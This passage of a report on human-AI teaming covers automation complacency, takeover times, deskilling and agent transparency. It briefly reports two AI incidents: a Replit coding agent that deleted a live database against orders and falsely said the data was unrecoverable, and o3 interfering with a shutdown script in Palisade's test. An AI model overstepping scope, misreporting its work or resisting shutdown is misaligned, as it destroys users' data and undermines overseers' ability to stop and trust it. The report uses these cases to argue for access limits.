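Some of the challenges conflict. An agent that adapts to the receptionist's habits may behave differently from one day to the next, which makes it less predictable. An agent that draws attention to every difficulty makes coordination more work. Designers often settle for an alarm with a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues observe that such alarms usually go off too early or too late. They recommend making agents directable through policies, which are limits that people can change without rewriting the agent's code. For example, the clinic could forbid the agent to move any cancer patient and lift the ban later.

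"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) argued that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into the kind of agreement people make with each other. It predicted that future agents would take part like a young child or a novice, interpreting language literally and anticipating poorly.

Later experiments supported the point about anticipation. The National Academies describe a study in which a computer program, called a synthetic teammate, filled one of three roles in controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It could exchange messages in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what the people needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. They also adopted the program's habits, and coordination broke down across the team. The program could converse but could not coordinate, and this difference is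 easy to overlook when an agent converses fluently.

### Do current agents meet the demands?

Agents built on language models are much less literal-minded than the machines that Klein's team knew. But Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that these agents still misinterpret incomplete instructions and then take wrong actions. The paper recommends that agents work as teammates under human guidance and ask for clarification when a goal is unclear. It is a position paper and does not measure how often agents fail to ask.

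In 2025, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested how AI agents handle missing information. They removed details from descriptions of real software faults and gave the agents a simulated user who knew those details. The models struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones, but performed significantly better when they interacted with the user. Newer models may be better at recognising when to ask, so it is worth testing each new agent for this ability separately from its skill at the task.

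In a well-known incident, also from 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his account, the agent deleted his live database although he had told it to change nothing, and then produced a message stating that he could not restore the data. He found that he could. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. One incident does not establish a failure rate, but this one shows how a false report makes a breach of scope worse. Replit's remedy limits the agent's access, which is close to what Klein and colleagues meant by a policy, and it works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

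Palisade Research, a US non-profit, tested redirection in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems, warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished, and told them to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the script in 7 runs out of 100. The situation was artificial, and the instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted. But people at work give conflicting instructions too, and a stop command that fails 7 times in 100 is too unreliable for an agent that can delete records.

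None of these cases tests the agreement itself. An agent can say it accepts a goal when nothing commits it to that goal, and analysts can only check whether its later actions fit. An occasional failure also does more harm with some of the four demands than with others. If an agent fails to ask a question, someone may have to redo an hour's work, but if it ignores an order to stop, it may do irreversible damage. Designers can therefore leave asking largely to the model and enforce scope and stopping by other means, such as access rights and a switch the agent cannot reach.

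### Does calling a machine a teammate change anything?

In a 1996 experiment with 56 participants, Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon separated being called a team from depending on each other's work. Each person worked with a computer on a survival problem, ranking items by their usefulness to someone stranded in a desert. The researchers independently varied whether participants were told that they and the computer belonged to the same team, with a shared colour and name, and whether they were told that their own evaluation would depend on the computer's performance as well as theirs.

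The shared name and colour had no detectable effect. But participants whose results depended on the computer saw it as more similar to themselves, rated its information more highly and changed their rankings more to match its suggestions. With only 14 people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the name and colour. It also used a simple text program, and they might have a larger effect when the machine converses fluently.

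Its most worrying result for a designer is that people conformed more to the computer because of how the experimenters described the evaluation, even though the computer's advice was no better. If an agent is often wrong, making people feel like its teammates could increase the number of errors they accept.

Nass and Groom later argued that robots make poor teammates. This does not contradict Nass's earlier findings, because people may readily treat a machine as a teammate even though it cannot do what a teammate must.

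In a later experiment, 54 teams worked with robots. The researchers varied whether they encouraged people to identify with their robot, and whether they encouraged them to identify with their team. Identifying with the robot increased trust in it, and identifying with the team increased trust in the other members. Teams that trusted their robots more also tended to perform better. Higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the robots too little before, so such experiments should also vary the machine's reliability.

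There is less evidence about effort. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming, cites findings that people often find working with AI less meaningful and motivating than working with another person, and tend to see the AI as a subordinate. These are reports of how people feel, and someone who finds a task less motivating may still work as hard at it.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) examined how much responsibility for decisions the agents had, although its title may suggest a study of what agents are called. An effect of changing that responsibility would not show what happens when a company renames its software a "digital colleague" without changing its powers.

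The experiments by Nass and by the robot researchers also leave open whom people blame when the pair fails. In law the position is clearer, since Zou and colleagues point out that agents are not formally accountable. They think that involving a person makes responsibility easier to assign, because a supervisor can often be the responsible party. But a receptionist who approves two hundred bookings an hour can be responsible on paper without any real chance to catch a mistake. The National Academies cite a more demanding standard from a NATO working group, which lists what a person needs for meaningful control:

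- freedom to choose
- the ability to affect what the system does
- time to engage with the system and change its behaviour
- enough understanding of the situation
- the ability to predict what the system will do

The receptionist probably fails the third condition whatever anyone calls the agent.

### Which disagreements change a design?

Bruni and colleagues, who build systems in which people work with machines, call the debate about tools and teammates "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead. They are right about much of the debate. Shneiderman and the National Academies committee both want a person in charge, and he would probably agree with the committee's objection to human-like features. On these points, either side would give the clinic the same agent.

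The two sides would design the machine differently to help the receptionist when she falls behind with her calls. The committee considers mutual back-up a benefit of teams, so its agent might detect the delay and take over some of the calls. It would have to monitor her work, which raises privacy questions, and show her which calls it had taken. Shneiderman's supertool would give her a button to hand over calls when she chooses. She would always know which calls she had handed over, but she would have to remember the button when she was busiest.

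Designers who see the agent as a partner and those who see it as a tool might also disagree about goals. Klein's seventh challenge requires an agent that can propose a different goal, such as cancelling the clinic's routine check-ups to make room for urgent cases. A designer who sees the agent as a tool might have it report only that there are too few places. The clinic could try both versions and count the missed urgent patients and unwanted changes, and measure how long the receptionist spends checking.

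Coactive design can handle such choices without deciding whether the agent is a teammate, because its interdependence table lists what each party needs from the other on each subtask. The word "teammate" still matters in training and advertising, where it may influence what people expect. A clinic that introduces the agent as a teammate should tell its staff which of the ten challenges the agent cannot meet.

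## Why do people lose track of work that a machine does well?

A receptionist who approves two hundred of an AI agent's bookings an hour will soon stop reading them closely. If the agent fails one morning, she may not know which doctors are full or which patients cannot wait. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who monitor a process instead of doing it lose awareness of it and, over time, the skill to do it. They are then slow to notice a failure and to take over.

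Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, traced the problem to designers who regard the operator as unreliable. They automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But when it fails, something is probably wrong with the process it controls too, so the operator needs more skill than usual after having had little practice.

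Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew most of her examples from industrial plants. An experienced operator can change a setting with a few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An operator who has only watched for a year may have become a novice again, unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy corrections.

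Operators also need a current picture of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a failing automatic system does not have that time.

Ironically, the company asks the operator to check a computer that it installed because the computer makes better decisions than the operator. The computer also works too fast for anyone to check each decision as it happens, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The National Academies committee accepts this limit for some fast military operations, where it expects people to switch the system off or change its behaviour after an error occurs, but not to intervene beforehand.

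### How awareness and skill slip away

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, who ran the best-known experiment on this problem in 1995, attributed it to five causes that need different remedies: lapses of vigilance, over-reliance on the machine, passive processing of information, changes in feedback and loss of skill.

**Vigilance** declines when little happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible", which is too strong, since Mackworth's watchers still caught most of the jumps. She recommended alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

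**Over-reliance**, or complacency, is different because the person may be wide awake but looking elsewhere. According to one definition in a 2021 review by MITRE, a US research organisation, the cause is "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people who had other tasks to do missed more of an automatic monitor's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did well when monitoring was their only task. It is sensible for a busy person to check a reliable machine less often, so this counts as complacency only when they check less than the machine's reliability justifies.

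**Passive processing** means receiving a result without working it out. A passenger may see every turn on a journey and still be unable to drive the route the next day. Psychologists have found that people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read. Bainbridge suspected that a display could be so easy to read that operators would learn little from it.

Operators get worse feedback when a machine corrects for a fault, because the correction conceals it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for this reason. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings nearly level while the aircraft slowed, and the crew did not realise how much correction it was applying. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

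Skills fade without use, though not all at the same rate. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes a study by Stephen Casner and colleagues of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had kept their ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand, but they were worse at navigating without the flight computer and at recognising failures without the automation. In another study, of 110 professional pilots, instructors rated hand-flying as weaker among those who used automation. The two studies agree more on the general danger than on which skills fade first.

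### The route-planning experiment

Endsley and Kiris had people choose routes in a car navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision. They compared five levels of automation.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person decides and acts without help |
| Decision support | The system suggests; the person decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | The system decides and acts if the person agrees |
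| Monitored AI | The system decides and acts unless the person vetoes it |
| Full automation | The system decides and acts; the person does nothing |

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They had also understood the situation less well before the failure. In Gawron's summary, the percentage of correct responses during that period was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation.

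Endsley and Kiris found that participants who used automation perceived the facts about as well as the others (level 1 awareness) but scored worse on what those facts meant (level 2). They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, because everyone had seen the same information and the trials were too short for vigilance to fade much. Participants at intermediate levels of automation lost less awareness, which suggested that designers could protect awareness by keeping people involved in decisions.

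The experiment was brief and used a simple task, so it could not test whether skills fade over months. A later experiment complicated the advice to use intermediate levels of automation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber gave 30 people a more demanding control task with several automation failures. People recovered less well from the failures when the machine had been carrying out the actions for them. They had better awareness when it helped with the harder thinking, but performance was worse when person and machine generated options together than when either did so alone.

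### What 18 experiments add up to

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work or did more within a stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

The experiments had measured different things in different units, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of 1 means that the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that it fell with every step up, and 0 means no consistent relationship. They then averaged the taus.

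| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Rises |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 | Falls |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Falls |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 | Falls, but only weakly (*p* = 0.056) |

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The trade-off holds on average, but four of the 11 awareness experiments found no relationship, and in two, including Endsley and Kaber's, awareness rose with automation.

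The loss was sharpest when the machine went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. A hospital program that lists likely diagnoses would fall on the safer side of the boundary, and one that recommends the drug would fall on the other. The researchers concluded that if people's ability to take over from the machine matters, they should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

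That advice rests on less evidence than the −0.90 suggests, because the figure averages only two results. The other four experiments didn't measure performance after a failure. The method also counted any statistically insignificant difference as a tie, which could hide real effects in small experiments. The explanation is plausible and fits the route-planning experiment, but designers should test carefully around that line.

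The more serious objection, which Jamieson and Skraaning raise in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone but students. In those four, the tau for routine performance was −0.82 in one, 0 in two and 1 in the other. Only one of the four measured recovery after a failure, and it found no relationship. In early results from Jamieson and Skraaning's own study of licensed nuclear power operators in a full control-room simulator, greater automation of procedures had no consistent effect on performance or workload, and awareness rose with each increase in automation.

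Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published the full study as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the trade-off. The early results support part of that reply, because they include no measure of how well operators performed once they had to work by hand. They still count against the claim that automation generally lowers awareness. Operators who know a plant well may use the time automation frees to look at the whole plant, which a student with a few hours' training cannot do.

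### The automation conundrum

Endsley extended the trade-off in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). Her "automation conundrum" is that as a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators become less aware and less able to take over when needed. Bainbridge had already written in 1983 that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) cites figures from companies' reports to California that illustrate the process. The test cars of Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, averaged 1,244 miles per disengagement (a handover from the software to the test driver) in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017. Someone who drives 11,000 miles a year would take over about nine times at the first rate and twice at the second.

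The improved car can still be safer overall despite the conundrum. Suppose the driver fails to recover in 10% of takeovers when there are nine a year, and in 20% when there are two. Missed recoveries would fall from 0.9 to 0.4 a year, even though the driver's failure rate had doubled. The car would be more dangerous only if recovery deteriorated faster than reliability improved, or if the remaining failures were much more severe. Endsley's general statement does not give the rate at which recovery deteriorates, so designers have to measure it for their own system.

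For this reason the automation conundrum matters most where a company counts the human supervisor as a safeguard. If the company assumes in its safety case that the driver will catch 90% of failures, and the driver catches only 80%, the driver misses 20% instead of 10%. The risk is then double what the company calculated, however reliable the software is. The experiments with nuclear operators give some hope that expertise and a good control room can slow the decline in awareness.

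### How long does it take to regain control of a car?

De Winter, Stanton and colleagues point out that drivers will have to take over from automated cars until the cars work perfectly. Many simulator studies have therefore timed how long drivers take to do so. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with study averages ranging from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, and less time in urgent situations.

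Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing was wrong and there was no urgency. They took from about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and about 6 after reading. At 110 km/h a car covers more than 180 metres in 6 seconds. The slowest drivers matter more to a designer than the median, because a warning timed for the median driver gives half of drivers too little time.

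Drivers can take back the wheel before they are fully in control of the car. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers who got 5 seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than those who got 7, but they checked their mirrors less and braked more. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. The drivers responded quickly but drove badly because they were still working out what was around them. A test that records only when drivers first touch the wheel will miss the poor driving that follows.

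Evidence about what drivers do before the takeover is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that earlier studies of partial automation had mixed results on both workload and how often drivers look away from the road.

### Does the pattern hold for generative AI?

Generative AI produces text, code or images on request, so the user of a chat assistant sets the pace and reads every answer. Vigilance should therefore matter less than it does for someone monitoring instruments, at least until agents work unattended for long stretches. Passive processing and poor feedback should matter more, because a wrong answer may be just as fluent as a right one. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but that is hard to achieve when the system cannot detect its own failure.

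Earlier studies had already shown that people can do worse once the tool is taken away. In 2023 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students GPT-4 for maths practice. Their practice scores rose 48%, but in an exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave teacher-written hints avoided most of the harm. In Poland, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4% afterwards. That system was not generative, and because the study was observational, other changes in the clinics may explain part of the fall.

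*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (January 2026), reports the closest recent parallel, a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers, mostly junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant while learning, and all then took a quiz without it. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults. The assisted group finished the coding about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

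How people used the assistant seems to affect how much they learned. Participants who had it write all the code scored below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, scored 65% or more. This resembles the distinction in the 2014 meta-analysis between analysing information and choosing actions. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. Researchers would have to assign the ways of using it at random to find out.

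**Checking the answers.** In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School reported three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions with an AI assistant available. The researchers secretly set the assistant to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people scored about 25 percentage points higher than an unassisted group when the assistant was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it. Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

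Professional training does not reliably prevent this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors on some cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half. Both experiments included far more errors than a good current model would make, so they measure how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often they will encounter one.

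**Understanding one's own work.** In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Afterwards 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed in later sessions, when participants could expect the question. The ChatGPT group also had weaker connections between brain regions. Newspapers reported this as harm to the brain, but it is better evidence that people were doing less of the work at the time. Quoting a sentence is a narrow test, and researchers would learn more by asking the writers to defend their arguments.

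Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025 and collected 936 examples of their use of generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had moved from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing tasks to overseeing them, which is the job Bainbridge described. The survey cannot show whether their work got worse, or whether confidence caused them to think less. Shaw and Nave's results are a reason to treat these self-reports with caution, since people who have just accepted a wrong answer may feel more confident in it.

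The measured effects on learning and checking are consistent with passive processing and over-reliance. But most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and several used chat assistants built on 2024 models. They show that people learn less while the machine does the work, but not that experts lose skills over years. None repeated the full 1995 design, which used several levels of automation followed by a sudden failure. That design would suit current agents well because they can work at several of those levels.

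Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The clinic could try this by having the receptionist rebook one doctor's patients herself each week. When the agent next fails, the clinic could compare her speed and errors with those of a colleague who had only approved the agent's bookings.

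## What should an agent show the person, and when?

Even if the clinic's receptionist keeps up her booking skills, she depends on what the screen shows about the bookings she leaves to the agent. Transparency is the extent to which an interface lets a person see an agent's goals, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. Everything on a screen takes time to read, so designers must choose what to show and when.

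### Three levels of agent transparency

Many experiments on this choice use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory for people who supervise robots. They combined Endsley's three levels of awareness with the belief-desire-intention model and with the engineer John Lee's advice that an automated system should display its purpose, process and performance. The model sorts what an interface can show about an agent into three levels:

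- **Level 1:** what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** why it is doing this, including its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in its predictions.

Each level supports one of Endsley's, helping the person perceive the agent's plan, understand the reasons for it and project its results. But in Endsley's model the higher levels build on the lower ones, whereas Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate aspects that a designer can combine. They suggest that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome (levels 1 and 3).

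Suppose an agent plans routes for a blood bank's vans, and a dispatcher approves each route. At 14:00 a hospital needs blood within the hour. The display might show the following.

| Level | What the dispatcher sees |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal and plan | Deliver to the hospital by 15:00; leave now and take the ring road |
| 2. Reasons | The bridge is 15 minutes quicker but closed, according to a report from 09:00 |
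| 3. Expected result | Arrives about 14:50; nine chances in ten of arriving by 15:00; school traffic is the main uncertainty |

The dispatcher knows that the bridge reopened at noon. If she saw only levels 1 and 3, she would probably approve the plan, because nine chances in ten seems good enough. Level 2 shows that the plan depends on an old report, so she can correct it. Leaving out the reasons is therefore safest when the person is unlikely to know anything relevant that the agent does not.

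Uncertainty is hard to display well. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, although it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. After reviewing the evidence, they favour ranges and graphics over single probabilities. They also recommend that military displays state the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people react strongly to possible losses. That advice suits a general choosing between plans better than a dispatcher deciding whether to send a second van. She needs to think about the one delivery in ten that arrives late, so her display should give the chances of both success and failure.

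An agent's display can show some of its reasons graphically. In a design by Kilgore and Voshell, which Chen and colleagues describe, an uncrewed vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it can reach the target, and its opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can see at a glance that the agent passed over the nearest vehicle because that vehicle lacked the right equipment.

### When the agent also needs to know about the person

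The original model covered only what the person learns about the agent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extended it so that the person and the agent share their goals, reasoning and projections with each other, and both keep track of who is responsible for which part of the work.

The person can intervene at each level. The dispatcher could add a second hospital to the trip (level 1), mark the closure report as out of date (level 2) or warn that unloading will take ten minutes longer than predicted (level 3). The levels affect one another, so the agent has to recalculate after a change. With the bridge open, it would choose a different route and predict an earlier arrival. If the van then got stuck, the agent would make a new plan because the van's position no longer matched the prediction.

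The agent can also show what it has inferred about the person. One project at the laboratory simulated a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers, and its screen included the robot's estimate of what the soldiers were doing. A soldier who sees "squad resting" while the squad is taking cover knows that the robot's next move may be wrong.

This version makes more work for the person, who now has to supply information as well as read it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues expected two-way communication to prevent overload by letting people specify what they need, but the experiments they reviewed mainly tested information flowing from the agent to the person. Gao and colleagues object that transparency's benefits depend on a mental model that both sides share and are currently using, which the model leaves out. For example, a new dispatcher who does not know that road reports go out of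 date will not see why the "09:00" on the screen matters.

### Do operators decide better when they see more?

The best-known test is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students played an operator who directed uncrewed vehicles ("UxV" covers any type) on missions, and for each mission an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions. In one block the display showed basic information about the plans, in another it added the agent's reasoning, and in the third it also added predictions and their uncertainty.

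The agent's recommendation was unsuitable in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants therefore had to judge when to overrule the agent, as the dispatcher does with the bridge.

People accepted more of the correct recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones when they had the fullest display. They also rated the system as more usable and trustworthy. Their workload and response times did not increase, although earlier research had found that transparency required more time and effort.

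Measuring both kinds of decision matters because more trust alone would not be an improvement. The agent was right in 15 of the 24 missions, so someone who trusted it completely would make 15 good decisions, or 63%. Someone who accepted 12 of the 15 correct recommendations and rejected 7 of the 9 wrong ones would make 19, or 79%, while trusting the agent less. In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues likewise expected a transparent display to lower trust in an unreliable agent.

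The experiment's fullest display added predictions and uncertainty together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The agent was also wrong three times in eight, which gave people a strong reason to read its explanations. A dispatcher whose agent is wrong once in 200 trips may stop reading them within a month, and a laboratory session is too short to show whether this happens.

Kimberly Stowers and colleagues addressed the first question by adding uncertainty as a separate step. Participants again performed best with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but this time they took longer to respond. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), the researchers also found that usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, even though performance rose. A company that chose its display based on what users said they liked might remove the information that helped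 them most.

### What the reviews found

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, covers five studies, including those by Mercado's and Stowers's teams. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies additional information made it worse. The results for trust and usability were inconsistent. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in another, showing the agent's reasoning raised trust and showing uncertainty did not.

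Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, which is surprising because the model is built on that theory. In this study, by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues, people followed the supply robot on a screen while watching for threats. A later experiment by the same team compared four displays. Participants who saw the robot's predictions as well as its reasoning answered more questions correctly about why it was acting and what it would do next. Also showing uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ. But an earlier experiment with the same robot (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*) found no effect on awareness or workload, and trust rose in only one group.

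Julia Wright and colleagues found a case where adding a detail to an agent's explanation made people perform worse. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the information, such as "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". The second group made better choices and accepted fewer bad recommendations than the first. The third did about as badly as the group that saw no reason.

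The researchers suspect that people could not tell what "1 hour" meant for the decision. In an hour, the fog could have cleared or thickened. The blood bank's display has the same weakness, and "closed at 09:00, not checked since" would help the dispatcher more than the time alone. When Wright's team repeated the experiment with information about both routes, showing the agent's reasons no longer helped overall, and people who were prone to complacency did worse when they saw the reasons. They could now compare the routes themselves, but may have used the agent's reasons as an excuse not to.

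In a more recent systematic review, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir analysed 17 experiments. The results generally favoured transparency but varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display. Awareness and performance improved without extra workload mainly when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The review forms part of van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which also reports his tests with ships that steer themselves to avoid collisions. In those tests, transparency affected awareness and performance but not workload.

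A null result can also come from effects that cancel out. In one experiment, some participants saw whether an automated adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each piece of advice. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice but more of the right advice too. Overall, they did no better than people without the labels.

Researchers also define "transparency" differently. Chen and colleagues define it as a quality of the interface, whereas Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of what the agent is doing. Under Bhaskara's definition, the claim that transparency improves awareness of the agent is true by definition. Researchers can test the claim only by varying what is on the screen and then measuring what people know.

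### Showing what the agent does now and explaining how it works

In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley separates transparency from explanation. Transparency keeps a person's picture of the agent up to date while it works, so that she understands what it is doing and can predict what it will do next. Explanation gives the reasons for the agent's past actions, and over time it builds her mental model of how the agent behaves.

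The dispatcher needs transparency at 14:00, when she has to approve the route. An explanation is more useful at the end of the shift, when she can review the day's trips and notice that the agent always accepts closure reports without checking how old they are. The next day she will check those reports first. Poor explanations would leave her equally suspicious of every route. Even with good explanations, what she has learned could become wrong after a software update.

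The two overlap, because level 2 of Chen's model also includes reasons. The distinction still helps a designer who is trying to fit everything onto one screen, because the material that builds a mental model can move to training or an end-of-day review.

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT developed a framework for explainable AI that uses the three levels of awareness to work out which explanations people need. A level 1 explanation covers what the system did or is doing. A level 2 explanation covers why it did this and what that means for its goals. A level 3 explanation covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would have to change for it to decide differently. For the van, a level 3 explanation might be that the agent would take the bridge if someone withdrew the closure report.

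Their method starts from the person's goals, as Endsley's task analysis does, and ends with questions like SAGAT's. The designer asks the dispatcher which route the agent would choose if the bridge opened, then checks her answer by running the agent. This tests her understanding directly, whereas many studies of explanations ask people whether they were satisfied. She could be satisfied with a clear, pleasant explanation and still be unable to predict what the agent will do.

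### Continuous displays, prompts and alerts

The dispatcher can receive the same information in three ways, and each uses her attention differently.

**A continuous display** lets the person look whenever they want and notice gradual changes. In a 2006 flight-simulator experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, pilots used an aid that advised them about ice buildup on the aircraft. Those who saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. But a continuous display works only if people keep looking at it, and it gets crowded when there are many agents. The National Academies recommend filters for shared displays so that people can show information about another role when they need it and hide it otherwise.

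**Prompts at milestones** make sure the dispatcher looks at the agent's work at particular moments, but they take up time even when all is well. Suppose she supervises 12 vans, each making one trip an hour with four prompts, and each prompt takes 30 seconds to read. She would spend 24 minutes of every hour reading prompts, plus the time it takes to return to what she was doing. Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey found in 2008 that people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications arrived at natural breaks in their own work, but a milestone in the agent's work may come while the dispatcher is in the middle of a telephone call.

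When a person sees an agent's recommendation can also affect her decision. In a 1997 study of flight planning by Philip Smith and colleagues, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite, 36% of those who saw a computer's poor recommendation before exploring the options themselves chose it. For rare, important decisions, a designer could let the person look at the map before the agent's choice appears.

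**Alerting only on exceptions** takes the least attention when trips go well. It requires a detector that recognises trouble, and when trouble is rare, most alerts can be false even if the detector is good. Suppose 20 trips in 1,000 go wrong, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the good trips. It will raise 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so nearly three in four alerts will be false, and two trips will go wrong without an alert.

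Chen and colleagues distinguish two responses that these errors affect. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions when none does. False alerts reduce compliance. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The two missed trips make reliance dangerous, because a dispatcher who hears no alert cannot tell a smooth trip from one where the detector failed. A small sign that the van's position has just updated would at least show her that the system is working.

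The best choice depends on how hard a mistake is to undo. The agent can change a route while the van is still moving, so a continuous display and an occasional alert may be enough. The last unit of a rare blood type is hard to get back once the agent hands it over, so a prompt beforehand is worth the interruption.

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) supports prompting people before an agent acts. In its experiment, 72 people completed three shopping tasks. They finished sooner when the agent acted on their behalf, but they felt more uneasy and less in control and were more likely to override it. A preview of the agent's next action, with the reason for it, reduced these losses of trust and control and made people quicker to check its actions. However, people who feel in control may still miss errors, and an override improves the result only if the agent's choice was wrong.

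### Can a language model's reasons serve as level 2?

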